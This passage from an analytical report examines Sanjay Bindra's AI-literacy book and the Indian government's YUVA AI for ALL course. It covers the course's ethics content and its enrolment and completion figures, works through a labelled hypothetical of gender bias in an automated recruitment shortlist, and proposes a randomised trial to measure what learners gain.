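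The introduction is more troubling on jobs. Outlook Business' *'Winning with AI' Shows How to Harness the New Tech*, an extract from the book, argues that generative AI will affect work more than any other part of life. Bindra and Magazine predict in the introduction that a professional "supercharged" by AI will be able to do the work of three colleagues, and they urge readers to become "the replacer, rather than the 'replacee'". That may be sound advice for one ambitious reader, but it can't work for everyone in an office where one person does the work of several, unless the amount of work grows just as fast. It also fits poorly with Bindra's later principle of protecting workers rather than jobs.

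By May 2026, Bindra thought parts of the book were already dated. He said the authors were considering two or three more steps for their next one, covering skills such as making, drawing and orchestrating. The first edition already includes image creation under WRITES and orchestration under DOES, so some of this would expand old material. That the book needs revising after a year also weakens the contrast between literacy and training, since people learn a grammar because it outlasts any particular text. Bindra's best defence is that agents have changed what people can do with AI, not just which product they use.

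His teaching at Ashoka follows the same practical approach. "The exam is actually what you build," he said, and there is no theoretical paper. Students use "vibe coding", in which they describe a program in plain English and AI writes the code. Bindra said that humanities students, including a couple who were almost completely blind, had built "amazing things" this way. Opening up programming to people it had largely excluded is an ethical gain in itself. But Bindra was assessed very differently at Cambridge, where he wrote essays and a dissertation. A working program shows that students can build something, but not whether they have considered whom it might harm. Bindra did not say whether he marks students on that.

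### An illustration: a recruiter automates a shortlist

Bindra's example of an AI-literate worker is a recruiter who automates hiring with Lovable or Emergent, services that build software from plain-language instructions. "I don't need to go to the IT department," he imagines the recruiter saying. The figures that follow are invented to illustrate what such a recruiter would and would not learn from the five steps.

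Suppose that 200 men and 100 women apply for a job. READS would help the recruiter summarise their CVs and translate those in other languages. WRITES would help with drafting the advertisement and the emails to candidates. ADDS covers automating the process and using data to decide whom to shortlist, and THINKS includes a skill on human resources. With DOES, the recruiter could hand all of this to an agent, including the rejections. The work might take an afternoon instead of a week.

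The software shortlists 60 of the men, or 30 per cent, and 18 of the women, or 18 per cent. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives a ratio of 0.6:

18% ÷ 30% = 0.6

Under the four-fifths guideline, which US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. Indian law prohibits employers from discriminating by gender in recruitment but sets no numerical threshold. The software would have had to shortlist 24 women to reach 0.8. If gender had nothing to do with the selection, chance would produce a gap this large only about 3 times in 100.

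The ratio is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the software is unfair. If 80 of the men and 24 of the women were qualified, and the software shortlisted only qualified people, it would have picked 75 per cent of the qualified candidates of each sex. It would then pass one common test of fairness but fail the four-fifths guideline. If 40 of the women were qualified instead of 24, it would have picked 75 per cent of the qualified men but only 45 per cent of the qualified women, and would fail both tests.

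To tell these cases apart, the recruiter needs a separate judgement of who was qualified, because the software's own scores are what needs checking. Deleting each applicant's gender would not be enough. If the software learned from the company's past hiring, it may still mark down career breaks or the names of women's colleges. Bindra warned about bias from training data in 2023, but the names of the five steps would not prompt the recruiter to count the results by gender.

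Other Indian courses do teach such checks. *Responsible AI Tour*, a course brochure from IIT Madras, one of India's leading engineering institutes, lists measuring bias and fairness, explaining a model's decisions, and audits in the first week. "Responsible AI" is the common business label for practices for keeping AI use fair, safe, lawful and explainable. A recruiter doesn't need all the mathematics in such a course, but does need to know when to consult someone who has learned it.

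The independence that Bindra admires makes accountability even harder to settle. An IT department can be slow, but it may be the only part of the company that would ask where the CVs are stored, test the software before use or keep a record of the software's decisions. If the recruiter builds the system alone, the company still has to decide who approves it, who can stop it and who will reconsider a rejected application. The book's advice on data leaks could help protect the applicants' CVs, but it would not give a rejected woman an explanation or a way to appeal.

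## The free government course and the figures on its reach

Bindra has reached his largest audience by far through a course he made for the Indian government. In the Ranjan and Bindra interview, he said the government had asked his company for an educational video to make every Indian AI literate. The result was YUVA AI for ALL ("yuva" is Hindi for youth), which the IT ministry launched in November 2025 under the IndiaAI Mission, its national AI programme. IndiaAI credits Bindra and Anuj Magazine as the creators. The course is free and self-paced, takes 4.5 hours and ends with a government certificate, according to News On AIR's *Government Launches ‘YUVA AI for ALL’ Free National AI Learning Course* (2025).

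The course treats ethics as a separate topic, unlike the five steps of *Winning with AI*. The outline below combines the curriculum on FutureSkills Prime, a training portal run by the ministry and the IT industry body NASSCOM, with the video counts in Coursera's *YUVA AI for ALL*.

| Module | Videos | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is AI? | 4 | History, everyday uses, strengths and limits |
| 2. The technology behind AI | 4 | Machine learning, generative AI and the CRAFT formula for writing prompts |
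| 3. Using AI to learn and create | 4 | CRAFT applied to study, writing and data analysis |
| 4. Using AI to think and plan | 2 | Planning, solving problems and making decisions |
| 5. AI ethics | 3 | Bias, privacy, transparency, accountability and the government's response |
| 6. The future of AI | 3 | Agents, careers and new ways of using computers |

Coursera, an online learning company, added the course in February 2026 and estimates that it takes nine hours, perhaps because the estimate includes time for the 11 assignments.

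### The ethics module

Ethics takes up three of the 20 videos, or about 40 minutes if they are all of similar length. IndiaAI's brochure, *YUVA AI for ALL* (2026), divides the ethics module into an introduction, a lesson on ethical concerns and a lesson on the government's response. If each lesson is one video, the lesson on ethical concerns covers bias, privacy, transparency and accountability in about a quarter of an hour. The first module also covers bias and opacity as limits of AI, and the fourth encourages responsible use.

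Fifteen minutes is enough to warn people that a model may be biased against women, or that they shouldn't paste a customer's medical records into a chatbot, but not to teach a recruiter how to compare selection rates or why two reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. A beginner's course can't be expected to teach that, but many of its learners will use AI at work without taking another.

The module is built around the FAST framework. The course descriptions don't explain the letters, but one learner's review on Coursera lists "fairness, accountability, safety, and transparency", which fits. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI, published principles under the same acronym in 2019, with sustainability in place of safety. FAST is closer to an ethics framework than anything in AI&Beyond's publicity, but it is unclear whether Bindra and Magazine devised or adapted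 it. It is also unclear whether the module was their idea or the ministry's, since ethical adoption of AI is one of the IndiaAI Mission's stated aims.

The module shows that Bindra still teaches about bias, which he left out of several later interviews. The published descriptions do not mention deepfakes or the other harms he named in his 2023 column, though the videos may cover some of these. The IT ministry publishes the course and also writes many of India's rules on AI, so it has little incentive to dwell on where those rules fail in the lesson on the government's response.

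### Targets, enrolments and completions

At the launch, the government aimed to reach one crore (10 million) citizens but gave no deadline. In January 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of mobilising ten lakh (one million) learners within a year, according to the government's Press Information Bureau in *YUVA AI for All a significant step towards democratising access to AI* (2026). The bureau's release from the previous week, *Rajasthan Hosts Regional AI Impact Conference* (2026), quoted him as saying the programme would train a million young people. The lower number was probably a first-year milestone, since the bureau's *Guinness Record Marks India’s AI Resolve* (2026) repeated the one crore target in February.

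In May 2026 Bindra said he believed close to half a million people had registered and "a bunch of them" had taken the course. That would have been half of the January target and 5 per cent of the original one. The Press Information Bureau's *Empowering India's Skill Ecosystem* (2026) put total enrolment six weeks later, on 8 July, at 85.27 lakh, or about 8.5 million, which was about 17 times his estimate.

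Eight million people probably did not sign up in six weeks. Bindra may have been using an old figure, or one that covered only some of the platforms that carry the course. According to the same July release, FutureSkills Prime has about 33 lakh registered users across all its courses. Even if all of them had enrolled in YUVA AI, some 52 lakh enrolments, about 60 per cent of the total, must have come from elsewhere. One likely source is iGOT Karmayogi, the government's training platform for its own staff, which has more than 1.7 crore users. Officials may take a course because a manager expects it, so high enrolment there would be weaker evidence of public demand. Someone who signs up on two platforms may also be counted twice.

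Far fewer people have finished the course. Kashmir Life's *786 Jammu Kashmir Candidates Trained in AI, 416 Certified Under FutureSkills PRIME* reports a written reply to parliament in which the government said more than 26.5 lakh people had completed it. The article is undated, but it gives FutureSkills Prime more users than the July release did, so the reply is probably later. The completion figure is more than twice the government's January target and about 27 per cent of one crore.

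Dividing completions by the July enrolment gives a completion rate of about 31 per cent, or less if enrolment has grown since. That is high for a free online course. Skilling for AI Readiness (SOAR), another government programme, had certified only about 13 per cent of its 2.3 lakh learners when a minister reported on it to parliament. Officials defended that rate by saying 5 to 15 per cent is typical of free online courses, according to Telecom Live's *Only 13% of 2.3 lakh enrolled learners in govt’s AI courses certified*. HR Katha reported that by August 2026 SOAR had certified over one lakh of its 5.17 lakh learners, or about 19 per cent. YUVA AI's completion rate may be higher because the course is short, or because many of its learners are civil servants.

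Neither the enrolment figure nor the completion figure counts certificates. IndiaAI also puts the videos on YouTube, but sends viewers who want a certificate to FutureSkills Prime. Someone who watches every lesson on YouTube may learn as much as a certified learner without appearing in any of these totals.

### Languages and the shopkeeper

In January the government said it would make the course available in eleven languages: Assamese, Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu. In February the Press Information Bureau described it as already available in eleven Indian languages. Three months later Bindra said that Sarvam, an Indian AI company, had translated the video or was translating it into twelve Indian languages, and he wasn't sure whether the result was out. He may have misremembered the number, or Sarvam may have added a language to the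 official list. His uncertainty about the release is harder to reconcile with the February statement, unless some versions were ready well before others. Coursera offers the course in English.

Translation matters because the course is meant for almost everyone. FutureSkills Prime lists farmers, homemakers and the self-employed among the intended learners and invites anyone who "can read, write and is curious". But that condition excludes the many Indian adults who can't read. The ministry has also sent out a vehicle, the Kaushal Rath, to take AI lessons to semi-urban and underserved areas (Digital India, *Kaushal Rath flagged off with “Yuva AI for All”*).

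Ranjan asked Bindra whether teaching a shopkeeper in rural Maharashtra was harder than teaching an executive. Bindra said he had taught executives and students but never shopkeepers or rickshaw drivers, and had "no idea" how the material worked for them. He said the video had probably reached some shopkeepers, "but we don't know". He guessed that they would be easy to teach because AI makes translation simple and lets people speak instead of type.

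Speech would help a shopkeeper who reads slowly, but it would not make a lesson on summarising documents useful to someone who rarely handles them. Bindra adapts his own bootcamps to each client. The government course uses a single national video, which includes Indian examples but can't be tailored to each trade.

### AI as a national mission

Bindra wants the government to treat AI as a national mission. He praised the teaching of AI in schools but thought separate schemes too small for a country of 1.4 billion people. The 85 lakh enrolments amount to about 0.6 per cent of the population. His main model is digital public infrastructure, which he said had cut friction, helped distribute subsidies and attracted investment. He calls the equivalent for AI "JanAI", or AI for the people.

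The government could respond by pointing to the IndiaAI Mission, to which it has committed about ₹10,000 crore (₹100 billion). Ranjan pointed out that talent is one of the mission's seven pillars. Bindra's complaint is about the subject's priority, which the prime minister has raised since Bindra spoke. In his Independence Day address on 15 August 2026, Narendra Modi announced a plan to train 10 million young people in AI, according to Outlook Money's *PM Announces AI Skilling for 10 Million Youth*.

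The comparison with digital infrastructure weakens Bindra's case for literacy. He said that 1.4 billion people use digital goods "without knowing they are digital", and hoped AI would reach them the same way, through applications on their own devices. A vegetable seller can take a digital payment without knowing how the payment network works. If AI spreads like that, most people will not need the literacy that the first of his three laws requires of everyone. Writing better prompts would not protect a farmer whose subsidy claim a model wrongly rejected, for example. Most people will need a service that works and someone to complain to when it doesn't.

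Bindra also named the Green Revolution, the campaign against smoking and population control as national missions that had worked. Population control is an awkward precedent because in 1976 and 1977 Indian officials with quotas to fill sterilised millions of people, many of them under coercion. The episode shows how a numerical target can distort a programme. With a free AI course, the likely problem is the much milder one of institutions signing people up to raise the total, whether or not they learn anything.

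Modi's new target could have the same problem unless the government defines "train". The target would have been 85 per cent met before he announced it if enrolling in YUVA AI were enough and learners of any age counted, but about a quarter met if people had to finish the course.

### What would show that people have learned something

Most people who rated the course on Coursera liked it. In June 2026 about 85 per cent had given it five stars and 11 per cent four, for an average of roughly 4.8. At that point Coursera listed 208 reviews and 50,399 enrolments, so about four learners in a thousand had written a review. People who drop out early are less likely to rate a course than people who finish and enjoy it.

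By October the number of reviews had doubled to 416. Many reviewers praise the simple language, and one, aged 12, was glad to learn at her own pace. These reviews are useful evidence that beginners can follow the lessons. Several reviewers also say they feel more confident, which could be good, but could also make them more likely to pass on an invented fact if they trust AI more without checking it any better. The learner who listed the four ethical principles also mentioned that it is important to verify AI's answers, but a review can't show whether he now does so.

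Test scores are better evidence if they can be compared with earlier scores. Hindustan Times' *Uttar Pradesh govt's ‘AI for All’ course sees 50,000 students achieve 70.41* (2026) gives the average score from a separate state course with a similar name. An average of 70 would be more impressive if the same students had scored 40 beforehand than if they had scored 68. The official releases on YUVA AI report the number of learners but not what they knew before and after the course.

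A fair test would also need a comparison group, because people who choose an AI course may already be more interested in AI than their classmates. The government can't easily withhold a free public course from anyone, but it could choose at random whom to encourage. Suppose, with invented figures, that a university has 2,000 new students and gives a random half of them an invitation and a free afternoon to take YUVA AI. Sixty per cent of the invited students finish it, while 10 per cent of the others find it by themselves.

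Two months later all 2,000 students do the same practical tasks. They have to find a false citation in an AI-written summary, decide which details of a customer's file are safe to upload, and say what they would check before letting software reject job applicants. The invited group gets 52 per cent of the answers right and the other group 47 per cent. The five-point gap understates what the course does, because many invited students never finished it and some of the others did. Dividing the gap by the difference in completion corrects for this:

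(52 − 47) ÷ (0.60 − 0.10) = 10 points

The course would then have raised scores by about ten points among students who finished it because of the invitation. This assumes that the invitation affected scores only by getting students to finish the course. The two-month delay matters because a quiz taken straight after a video mostly tests short-term memory. Practical tasks matter because a learner who can recite "fairness" and "accountability" may still upload the customer's file.

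Such a trial would cost little compared with a ₹10,000 crore mission, and the ministry could repeat it in each language and with farmers or shopkeepers instead of students. Bindra could also use it to answer Ranjan's question about the shopkeeper in Maharashtra.
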